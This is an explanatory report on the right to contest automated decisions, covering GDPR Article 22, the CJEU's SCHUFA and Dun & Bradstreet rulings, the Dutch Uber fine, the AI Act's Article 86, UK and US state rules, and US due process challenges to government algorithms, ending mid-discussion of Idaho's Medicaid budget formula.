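# Contestability by Design: Challenging AI Decisions and the Developers Behind Frontier Models

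## What does it mean to contest an automated decision?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that a human makes by largely following the software's output. A decision system is contestable if the people it affects can challenge a decision and someone is obliged to answer and, where warranted, change it. People have long used appeals and complaints to fight court judgments, tax bills and refusals of permits. Contestability became a subject in law and computer science once organisations began to hand decisions about people to software. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) gives university admissions, loans and the distribution of COVID-19 vaccines as examples. Contestability by design means building ways to challenge decisions into a system from its first planning to its retirement, instead of adding an appeal form at the end.

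### A driver loses an account

Suppose a driver earns a living through a ride-hailing app. Passengers rate each trip from one to five stars, and over several months the driver's average falls below the company's minimum. During that time, a fraud-detection program also flags several of the driver's trips because the routes were longer than expected, which can be a sign of fare padding. One morning the driver cannot log in and finds a standard message about a breach of the terms and conditions. No employee has reviewed the case. The driver took the detours because roadworks had closed a bridge on the usual route, and the company has never checked whether passengers give drivers lower ratings for having a foreign accent.

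This driver is invented, but the facts are close to those of a case in which the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million in August 2026. Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber also denies ever automating a permanent closure.

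The driver is the decision subject, the person whom the automated decision concerns. The ride-hailing company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions. It set the minimum rating, let a fraud flag close an account without an employee's approval, and chose who, if anyone, reads complaints. The developer, which may be the same company or an outside supplier, built the software. It chose earlier which past trips served as examples of fraud and how many honest drivers the program may flag for every cheat it catches. Third parties, such as trade unions, campaign groups, regulators and courts, did not make the decision but may help to challenge it or judge it. In the Uber dispute, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers to CNIL, the French data protection regulator, as CNIL's *Automated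 decisions* (2026) recounts.

### Four demands that people confuse

The driver might want an explanation, a human review, an appeal, or a change to the rule itself. Getting one of these does not guarantee the others, though people often talk as if it did.

An explanation describes how a decision was made. Here it would give the driver's average, the company's minimum and the list of flagged trips, and the driver's account would stay closed. A justification gives reasons why the decision is right under a stated norm, such as the ban on fare-padding in the driver's contract. The company could accurately explain that the program flagged four trips and still have no justification, because four detours around a shut bridge are not fraud.

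A lawsuit can be solely about getting an explanation. Drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud went to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal to get information about their personal data, according to WageIndicator's labour-law database entry *April 2023*. The court held that Uber could not use trade secrets to justify withholding information relevant to explaining algorithmic decisions, and in October 2023 Uber was ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Winning these rulings would not by itself restore a driver's account.

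Human review means that a person with the competence and authority to change an automated decision reconsiders it. A support agent who sees only the word "fraud" and a script of replies cannot do this. A reviewer would need the trip records, a way to learn about the roadworks, and the power to reopen the account. But review can happen without any input from the driver, and the reviewer may well be an employee who applies the same minimum rating as the software did.

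In an appeal, the driver is a party who can bring evidence and arguments, and someone has to reach a decision on them. The driver needs grounds for objecting as well as a procedure. Kaminski and Urban distinguish procedural from substantive contestation. As *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises them, procedural contestation gives people a process for objecting without necessarily linking it to particular rights, while substantive contestation also includes the grounds on which the objection can rest. A driver with only the procedure gets a hearing but may have no rule to rely on. If nothing in law or contract limits what the company may do with star ratings, the appeal body can hear the driver's case and still confirm the account closure. The same article argues that the system's operator should have to show that a decision was fair, rather than the challenger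 having to show that it was unfair. This could decide the case for a driver who has never seen how the fraud program works.

Now suppose that detours are no longer at issue and the driver's rating really is below the minimum. The explanation is complete, the reviewer finds the arithmetic correct, and the appeal fails. The driver can still contest the rule or the system, by asking whether passengers' ratings should end anyone's livelihood and whether the company should have tested them for bias. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 real disputes and identifies challenges to a system's outputs, its design, the context of its application, the practices of the institution behind it, and its environmental effects. All but the environmental kind readily apply to the driver's case. The account closure is an output, the detour detector is part of the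 design, the use of customer feedback as grounds for dismissal belongs to the context of application, and closing accounts before hearing from drivers is an institutional practice.

Which of these the driver can pursue depends on choices that someone makes beforehand. Lyons and colleagues (2021) propose that organisations specify what people can contest, who can contest it, who is accountable, and what type of review applies. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* also describes this scheme. Standing is the entitlement to bring a challenge before a particular body. A form that accepts only complaints about one's own account gives the driver standing to challenge the closure but nobody standing to challenge the formula.

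### Why anyone should be able to contest

The simplest reason to allow challenges is that decisions are sometimes wrong and the person affected often knows why, as the driver knows about the bridge. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which deals with government systems, adds that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors. In the same way, one driver's appeal might lead the company to every driver who took the same detour. But this reason depends on an empirical assumption. If reviewers turned out to make more mistakes than the program, the aim of correcting errors would count against human review.

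Other defences do not depend on the error rate. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* notes that some scholars value contestability in itself, as something fundamental to democratic societies, but that far more often they see it as a means to other values such as justice and autonomy. It cites Lyons and colleagues for the view that contestability is a means. Another defence appeals to dignity. A driver accused of fraud can give reasons for what they did, and a company that acts on the accusation without listening fails to treat them as a person, even if the accusation is true and the program never errs. But this argument gives little guidance on how much of a hearing is enough, or on which decisions are too trivial to need one.

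Kaminski and Urban argue from procedural fairness for an individual right to contest AI decisions. They model it on due process, the American constitutional principle that the state must normally give notice and a hearing before it deprives someone of liberty or property. Due process binds governments, but the driver is challenging a company, so the analogy needs justification. The usual justification is that the driver depends on the company. A driver whose income comes through one app cannot bargain over the minimum rating and may have few alternatives. "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income," Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, said of the Uber drivers in the statement Reuters quotes.

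Dependence also leads to the worry about arbitrary power, which its holder can use without giving reasons to anyone. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens retells an argument that the modern concept of accountability goes back to William I of England, who in 1085 required the property holders in his realm to render a count of what they possessed. Subjects then accounted to the sovereign, but over the following centuries the relationship almost completely reversed, and authorities now account to citizens.

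These reasons call for different systems, so it matters which of them a designer or legislator has in mind. Someone who cares only about error might accept a statistical audit of closed accounts, done without hearing from any drivers. Dignity and fairness require the company to hear from the driver whose account it closed. Someone worried about arbitrary power will want a judge from outside the company, even if its internal reviewers are courteous.

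### Accountability, step by step

Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, wrote his article about the European Union, where complaints of "accountability deficits" were common but hard to test because the term "accountability" had become so vague. He proposed a narrow definition, under which accountability exists when an actor must explain and defend its conduct to a forum, the forum can question the actor and judge its account, and the actor may face consequences.

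In the driver's case, the actor is the company, and the forum, the body or public to which an actor answers, is a tribunal. Bovens points out that a forum need not be the actor's superior. A parliament questions ministers to whom it has delegated power, but a court holds to account people who never worked for it. The company must come forward and address the tribunal itself, so a press release does not count. It tells the tribunal what it did, provides the logs and explains why the closure was right. The tribunal then asks questions, for instance whether the fraud program accounts for roadworks, and passes judgement, perhaps that the closure was unjustified. Consequences may follow, such as annulment, compensation or bad publicity.

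Bovens includes consequences in the definition because without them an account is just information that the actor chose to share. The consequences only have to be possible, so a forum that finds the conduct acceptable has still held the actor to account. He avoids the word "sanction" because it would exclude ombudsmen, officials who investigate complaints and get people redress but in many countries cannot punish anyone. His list of consequences also includes the veto, which lets a forum block or amend the actor's decision.

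This definition excludes several things that are taken for accountability. Publishing the company's rating formula would be transparency, which helps a forum but does not create one. Consulting drivers before adopting the formula would be participation, which lacks justification, judgement and consequences. Bovens describes accountability as inherently retrospective, though he concedes that the line between reviewing past decisions and shaping future ones is thin in practice. For example, before a meeting in Brussels, a parliamentary committee may require a minister to justify a position and adjust it if the committee is not convinced.

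Pi and colleagues extend the model beyond Bovens by treating the affected people themselves as the forum. This suits a strike or a public campaign, where challengers can put pressure on a company that refuses them, but not a lone driver. The driver can ask questions and form a judgement, but the company doesn't have to reply and faces no consequences for staying silent. Bovens had a similar doubt about citizen panels, which he thought often lacked the possibility of judgement and sanction. Legal standing before a tribunal makes up for the driver's lack of power to compel a reply or impose a sanction.

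Another difficulty is what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. One team wrote the detour detector, another set the threshold, and a manager who has since left decided against human checks. A forum can hold the organisation liable as a whole, make the person at the top answer for everyone, hold any member responsible for what the group did, or hold each individual responsible for their own part. Bovens finds the individual approach morally far more adequate than holding everyone liable for the group, but notes that courts often hold the organisation liable because this spares them the work of finding out who did what. The driver has no reason to object to the courts' approach, because the driver wants the account back.

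### Accountability and command

Command is the power to tell an actor what to do. It is narrower than what Bovens calls control, which also includes financial incentives, general laws and accountability. Orders and directives are not accountability in themselves, because they do not work through a procedure in which the actor explains and justifies to a forum what it did or plans to do.

Suppose the tribunal annuls the closure and sends the decision back to the company to be made again, which lawyers call a remand. The tribunal does not dictate the new result. The company must reconsider, taking the roadworks into account, and may close the account again if it finds good evidence of fare-padding. The tribunal might also impose a standstill, which bars the company from carrying out the closure while the case is pending. The tribunal never chooses the rating formula, whereas the company's head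 of operations can tell the engineers to lower the minimum and drop the detour flag for every driver by Monday, without a complaint or a hearing and without giving the engineers a reason.

Some remedies fall between a remand and an instruction. IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says* reports that in 2021 the Amsterdam district court said that Uber should reinstate six drivers, in what Uber called a default judgment given in its absence. An order to reinstate resembles an instruction in that it fixes the outcome, which a remand does not. But it rests on a judgement about past conduct and applies to only six accounts. If tribunals annul one detour case after another, the company will probably rewrite its detector without being instructed to, though it still chooses how. As Bovens observes, actors anticipate bad verdicts and adjust their policies.

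### From the driver to the frontier developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and software or carry out tasks across many fields. A training decision is its choice to start or continue training a model, and a release decision is its choice to make a model available, whether to the public or only to its own staff. Either may affect far more people than the closing of one driver's account, but neither is about any particular person, so it is unclear who would have standing to contest it, in which forum, and under what norm. The first half of the inquiry is about decisions on individuals, where law and practice are oldest. The second half is about whether affected people can make a frontier developer answer for a training or release decision, and get it changed where warranted, without giving a new body the power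 to command the developer.

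## Which legal rights does a person have against an automated decision?

In the European Union, the driver's main protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law on personal data that has applied since 2018. The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's personal data, which here is the ride-hailing company. Article 22 bans certain automated decisions, with three exceptions that are subject to safeguards.

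### The ban, the exceptions and the safeguards

Under Article 22(1), a person has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Closing the driver's account meets these conditions because no employee took part in the decision and it ended the driver's income. Recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. Software that only picks which advert someone sees usually falls outside the article because the choice has no comparable effect on that person.

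*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) was the first chance for the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The court read the article's "right not to be subject" as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. A driver who never learns that software closed the account therefore has the same protection as one who complains on the first day, and a regulator can act against the company in either case.

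Software may still decide alone if the automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. Otherwise a deployer may not leave the decision to software, however accurate the software is. For a ride-hailing company, the contract exception matters most, and much depends on the word "necessary". The company can argue that it could not run its service if employees checked every flag from its fraud program. The driver can reply that employees need to check only the few flags that would close an account, so full automation is convenient rather than necessary.

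A deployer that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a statute, the statute must contain suitable safeguards, so a person's rights against a tax office or benefits agency may differ from country to country. Even where automated decisions are permitted, Article 22(4) lets a deployer base them on sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or trade union membership, only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

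These safeguards are limited. The controller, not an outside body, provides the human intervention, and Article 22 does not require the company to keep the account open during the review. The article also does not list the grounds on which a challenge should succeed. In Kaminski and Urban's terms, the right to contest is mostly procedural. The driver has to find the grounds elsewhere, for instance in discrimination law or in Article 5 of the GDPR, which requires controllers to process data fairly, keep them accurate, and be able to demonstrate that they do so. A driver whose detours the company recorded as fraud could argue that the record is inaccurate, and the company would have to defend it.

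If the reviewer upholds the closure, the driver can complain to the national data protection authority, which enforces the GDPR, and can go to court if the authority rejects the complaint. The driver can also sue the company directly.

Companies can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, but that person has to do more than approve the algorithm's output. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), consulted on this point in March 2025 and announced guidance that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the AP argued in its draft that human assessors must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted. An employee who approves every flag against a driver without looking at the trips would not meet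 that standard.

### When one firm calculates and another decides

The driver's company both rates its drivers and closes their accounts. In consumer credit, one firm often calculates a person's score and another decides whether to lend, and for several years it was unclear whether Article 22 applied to the scoring firm.

*OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case, concerned SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. Its scores estimate the probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan. To calculate a score, SCHUFA assigns the person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group has behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and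 described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only sent information to its clients, and that the clients made the decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse in October 2018, lost there in June 2020, and appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw that SCHUFA's argument, if correct, would leave a gap in legal protection. Whoever takes an automated decision must give "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the lender took the decision, SCHUFA owed OQ no such information, and the lender could not supply it because SCHUFA had never shared its method. The court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be the decision.

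The CJEU held that an agency makes an automated decision when it automatically establishes a probability value about a person and a third party "draws strongly" on that value to establish, carry out or end a contract with them, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. The court read "decision" broadly, to cover acts that affect a person in many ways, and relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank almost always refuses a loan when it receives a poor score. It also accepted the argument about the gap in legal protection.

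The ruling makes the agency answerable for how its clients use its score. The score is a decision if a bank follows it in nearly every case, but may not be if the bank weighs it against payslips and a conversation with the applicant. The CJEU did not say how strong the reliance must be. The agency may not know how each client uses the score, and a rejected borrower knows even less. In practice, a regulator or court will have to establish how banks behave, as the Wiesbaden judges did, before the borrower can use the right.

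Once the score counts as a decision, the agency also needs one of the three exceptions. SCHUFA had no loan contract with OQ, so the question was whether German law authorised the score, and the CJEU sent that question back to the court in Wiesbaden. That court had already expressed serious doubts about the German provision on scoring. The provision regulates the use of a probability value but not its creation, and after the ruling its creation needed authorisation.

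Regulators and courts have since applied Article 22 to other credit scoring cases. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 Austria's data protection authority found automated credit indicators unlawful, that in November 2025 a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual calculations, and that in August 2026 a Berlin court ruled against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

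### What the company must explain

Article 22 does not mention an explanation. Recital 71 does, but a recital guides interpretation and creates no duty on its own, so lawyers disputed for years whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Those who thought it did relied on Article 15(1)(h), which lets a person ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. That phrase could mean a general description of the system or an account of the particular decision.

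The CJEU settled much of this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as too low. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic to her. The agency challenged the order in court, citing trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. The judges found that it had told CK only that certain socio-demographic data about her had received equal weight. CK then asked the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, to make the agency comply. The city refused because it considered that the agency had already done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new.

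CK challenged that refusal, and the Vienna court hearing the case appointed an expert to say what information she needed. The expert said she needed her personal data as the agency had used them, the mathematical formula, the value the agency assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check the answer, the agency would also have to produce a list of the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had reason to want this check because the result the agency reported to CK did not match the result of the profiling that led to her refusal.

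An explanation of an automated decision must enable the person to understand and challenge it, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The agency therefore has to describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. This includes accounting for a mismatch like the one in CK's case. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* points out that a complex formula or a detailed list of every computational step is not enough, because neither would be intelligible to the person. The CJEU suggested that it might be sufficient to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

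Telling a person what would have changed her score could help her more than giving her the formula. Suppose an agency awards points for age, number of addresses in the last three years and district, and a customer receives 20, 10 and 25. Her total is 55, and the phone operator requires 60. If the agency tells her only that it uses "equal weighting", she has nothing to check, and if it gives her the formula, she learns only that it adds three numbers. But if it says that she would have scored 65 with one recent address instead of three, and she has lived in one place all that time, she knows which record to dispute.

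The same sentence doesn't help her if the address record is right and she objects to losing points for her district. Answering that objection requires a justification, but the ruling requires only an explanation.

Dun & Bradstreet's remaining defence was trade secrecy. Austrian law supported it, since as a rule it denied people access to their data where access would compromise a business secret. The CJEU found that general exclusion incompatible with the GDPR. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case. The full title of CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* adds "but must explain it". A challenger such as CK may never see the disputed material and depends on the authority or court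 to examine it diligently, but the company can no longer decide alone what to withhold.

The CJEU ruled on OQ's case more than five years after her first complaint, and on CK's more than five years after an Austrian court had ruled in her favour. Both cases then had to go back to national courts. The rulings help later borrowers and customers much more than they helped OQ, who wanted a loan in 2018, or CK, who wanted a cheap phone contract.

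### The Uber fine

The AP's sanction against Uber is the largest so far for automated decisions under Article 22, and the facts are simpler than in the credit cases. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems monitored how drivers in Europe drove and how passengers rated them. Uber temporarily deactivated accounts when the software suspected fraud or when ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The CNIL, which worked with the AP on the case, says the AP treated these as automated individual decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention". The effect on drivers was significant because they could not earn on the platform while their accounts were blocked.

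The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers clearly enough that software was making these decisions. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) identifies the provisions as Articles 13 and 14, which require a controller to give this information without waiting for a request. The two findings are connected because a driver who does not know that a decision was automated has no reason to ask for a human.

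Uber told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually short and that its policies include human review and a way to dispute a suspension. It also says it dropped the disputed practices years ago, and the AP agrees that they have stopped. The two sides contradict each other on permanent deactivation, and the appeal may have to determine whether employees took part in those decisions and what they did.

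Even if Uber describes its dispute process accurately, a review that begins after an account is closed does not answer the charge that software made the decision alone. Under Article 22, the right to human intervention is a condition for using one of the exceptions, and it does not turn an automated decision into a human one. Monique Verdier of the AP said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

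Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers a single year and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, so it understates how many drivers were affected, though nobody has published the total. The AP based the fine on Uber's turnover, about €44.5 billion in 2025. PPC Land calculates that the fine is 1.85% of turnover, a little under half the 4% maximum.

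Uber's appeal was pending when Mills & Reeve published *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* in November 2026. Uber is also contesting two earlier Dutch fines that arose from the same French complaint, €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data to the United States. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or were under challenge. The AP's reasoning may be upheld even if the fine is reduced.

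The drivers receive no money from a fine, and it does not reopen their accounts. The Swiss group PersonalData.io, which had helped the French drivers seek their data, told Reuters it was preparing a class action for compensation.

### The Dutch draft on explanations

In April 2026, four months before the Uber decision, the AP published a 31-page draft on the right to an explanation. It invited comments until 26 May and planned to publish final guidance later in the year, according to *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, CPDP's notice for a workshop on the draft. As a draft from one national authority, it is not binding, but it turns the CJEU's general test into instructions that a company could follow.

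The Dutch data protection authority (AP) distinguishes between a general and a specific explanation. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the general explanation covers the decision process, the categories of data it may use and the overall weight of each factor. Organisations should offer it unprompted, usually before the decision, for example when someone fills in an application form. The specific explanation covers one person's decision and is available on request. It contains the personal data that affected the decision, the weight of each factor in that case, intermediate steps such as scores or categories, and the relationship between the data and the result. An organisation normally has one month to answer, and can take two more in complex cases if it says so within the first month.

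The driver would learn from the general explanation, before the first trip, that a fraud program monitors detours and that low ratings can close an account. The specific explanation would list the four trips and show how much they counted. The AP also wants plain wording. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) gives the draft's example of a bad explanation, in which a bank tells an applicant that a high score on "FEAT_1_V.0.1" led to the rejection. In a better one, the bank names the requested loan amount as the most influential factor. Relying on an Amsterdam court ruling, the AP advises against "may", "could" and "possibly" because these words leave people unsure what the organisation did in their case.

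An explanation can reveal a ground for challenge that the person could not have suspected. The AP describes a Finnish man whose loan application an automated system rejected. He asked why and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish.

How much a company can explain depends on its model, and here the AP is more demanding than the CJEU has been. A small linear model is easy to explain. The AP's example predicts house prices in Groningen as €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre, so anyone can see how size affects the price and work out that a house of 80 square metres comes to €500,000. A model with many interacting factors can't be read this way, so companies use other techniques. Factor weighting estimates how much each input contributed to one result. A comparative explanation describes what data would have changed the result, as in the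 example of the three addresses.

The CJEU suggested that a comparison of this kind might be enough. The AP doubts that it always is, citing an interdisciplinary study which found that no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it. It adds that no technique yet appears sufficient for the most opaque models. An organisation must therefore check before deployment whether it will be able to explain its decisions. If courts follow the AP, companies will have to keep many machine-learning models out of decisions that fall under Article 22, or have a person make the actual decision. If courts follow the CJEU's suggestion instead, a well-chosen comparison could satisfy the law even where nobody understands the model as a whole.

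The AP also holds that asking a language model why it gave an answer does not produce a valid explanation, because the model cannot examine its own parameters or training. For example, an output stating that the square root of 9 is 3 because 3 times 3 is 9 shows why the answer is correct, but not how the system arrived at it.

Organisations may limit an explanation to protect trade secrets or to stop people gaming the system. The AP would allow this only if there is a concrete risk and the organisation tells the person that the explanation is incomplete, why it is incomplete, and how to complain. This will matter most in fraud detection. A ride-hailing company can plausibly say that publishing its detour threshold would help cheats stay just below it, but it could still tell the driver which four trips it counted.

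Few people will use these rights if they do not know about them. In an AP survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, published in the same month as the draft, nearly two in five did not know they had a right to human intervention.

### A proposed rewrite, and the AI Act's own right

Article 22, on which these rights rest, may change. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed amending it as part of a package of changes to digital laws called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. It would also settle the argument about necessity in the deployer's favour, by letting an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The Dutch government warned that some of the package's amendments go beyond simplification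 and threaten core principles of data protection. In August 2026 PPC Land described the text as still in flux.

PPC Land comments that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the Commission's proposed wording. That is probably right for the contract exception, because Uber could have argued that its service needed automated checks without explaining why employees could not do them. The finding that Uber had not informed its drivers would stand, since it does not depend on Article 22's exceptions. The proposal would also keep the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision, so a company that offered none of them would still be in breach.

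Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, gives people a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system in most of the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit, education, access to public benefits and the management of workers. The decision must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

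Article 86 is broader than Article 22 in that it also applies when a human makes the final decision with the system's help. A bank whose loan officers consider a score together with other evidence might fall outside Article 22 but still owe the applicant an explanation under Article 86. Article 86 is narrower in that it gives the person a right to an explanation but not to human review or to contest the outcome, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide such an explanation.

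Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that entered into force a few days earlier postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but refers to the same category of systems, so a person who invoked it in late 2026 could expect the deployer to reply that the high-risk classification it depends on does not apply yet.

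### The United Kingdom, California and Colorado

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU, then loosened them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. For most automated decisions, an organisation there no longer has to fit one of the three exceptions. It can rely on its legitimate interests, a legal basis that requires it to weigh its own purposes against the effects on people, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data. It must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Mills & Reeve, a British law firm, calls this framework more permissive than the EU's but warns that it would not necessarily have made Uber's process lawful.

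A London driver therefore can no longer argue that the company should not have let software decide at all, but keeps the right to an answer afterwards. A prompt and competent review limits the loss to a few days' income. If the review is slow or careless, the EU's ban would have protected the driver much better, because it requires someone to look at the case before the income stops.

California regulates automated decisions through consumer privacy law. Regulations from the California Privacy Protection Agency require businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions to comply with new duties by 1 January 2027. Significant decisions are those about lending and other financial services, housing, education, healthcare, and employment or contract work, including suspension and dismissal. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human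 decision-making. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

A business covered by the rules must give notice before it uses the technology, explain on request how the technology processed the person's data to reach the result, and let people opt out. It can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision. EU law does not give businesses this choice between an opt-out and an appeal. SB 947, a separate California bill of 2026, concerns automated systems in dismissals.

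Colorado's SB 26-189, also from 2026, provides for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", a limit that neither Article 22 nor the UK Act contains. A company could use that phrase to argue that reviewing a small decision would cost more than the decision is worth. The argument would be strongest in cases like CK's €10 phone contract. A court order restricts enforcement of the Colorado law, so for now residents cannot count on the authorities to enforce even this qualified right.

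### One person, one decision

These rights belong only to people about whom a deployer has made a decision. OQ could ask about her own score, and her case changed the position of every borrower in the EU, but Article 22 gave her no right to make SCHUFA stop using a factor for everyone. The French drivers complained together through an association, but about accounts that Uber had closed to identifiable people. A driver who objects to dismissals based on customer ratings, but whose own account is open, has nothing to contest under these rules. A data protection authority can look beyond the individual case and prohibit a practice, but it decides whether to do so.

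The table compares the EU, UK and California rules as they stood in late 2026.

| Rule | Who is covered | What triggers the right | What the deployer must explain | Who reviews | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | People whose personal data an organisation subject to the GDPR processes | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which others draw strongly | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, in a form that allows a challenge | A person acting for the controller | Data protection authorities, with fines of up to 4% of turnover; courts |
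| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a deployer's decision that relies on most kinds of Annex III high-risk system | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights; a human may have taken it | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Nobody; the right is to an explanation only | National authorities that supervise AI systems |
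| UK GDPR, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | People whose personal data an organisation subject to UK law processes | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the automated decision | A person acting for the controller | The UK data protection regulator; courts |
| California's automated-decision rules (compliance by 1 January 2027) | California residents, including workers, who deal with businesses covered by the state's privacy law | A significant decision in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | The purpose, the logic as applied to the person's data, and the outcome | A qualified human with power to overturn, if the business offers an appeal in place of an opt-out | The California Privacy Protection Agency and the state attorney general |

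## What happens when people challenge government algorithms in court?

The driver from the earlier sections relies on the GDPR because a private company closed the account. When a government agency's software cuts someone's benefits or threatens their public job, that person can also use public law, which governs how the state uses its powers and is much older than data protection law. In most democracies, public law requires an agency to tell people about a decision against them, give reasons and hear their side, and it lets courts check whether the agency did so.

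Judges ask whether the agency had the power to act, followed a fair procedure and can support its decision with reasons, not whether it made the best decision. Suppose a formula cuts a disabled woman's care budget to $30,000 a year. She does not win just because the judge would have given her $35,000, but she can win if the agency cannot tell her why her budget fell, because then she cannot find out whether somebody recorded her needs wrongly.

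### How much process is due

In the United States, these duties rest on constitutional due process and on particular statutes. Due process protects property, which includes benefits that a statute entitles someone to and a teacher's job during the term of the contract. Lawfare therefore treats contestability in much of government as a legal requirement and not just good practice.

The Supreme Court set the test for how much process a person is due in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits and argued that the government owed him a hearing before it stopped paying. Under the test, a court weighs the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk of losing it by mistake under the existing procedure, the likely value of an extra safeguard, and the government's interests, including what the safeguard would cost. The Court ruled against Eldridge because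 it thought such cases depended mostly on doctors' written reports, so a hearing after payments stopped was enough. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before welfare payments stopped, because the recipients might have nothing else to live on.

The test favours challengers who can show that a system often errs. They usually need information from the agency to show this, so disputes over software often begin with a dispute over what the agency must disclose.

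In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that software can also bypass the procedures American law provides for making and applying rules. The public can comment on a draft of a general rule, and a person can ask for a hearing when a rule is applied to them. But a programmer who translates a benefits statute into code may change the rule by mistake, and the software then applies the changed rule to everyone without either procedure. Citron's main example was Colorado's benefits system, into which programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules. She proposed that systems record the rules behind each decision, that hearing officers explain any reliance on a computer's output, and that agencies open their code to scrutiny.

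### Idaho's disability budgets

Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho to live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. Each participant gets an annual budget for help. In 2011 the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare notified participants of new budgets, some as much as 42% lower, according to the complaint quoted by Courthouse News. The department called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets" and would not disclose its formula, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an account by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that filed the lawsuit in January 2012.

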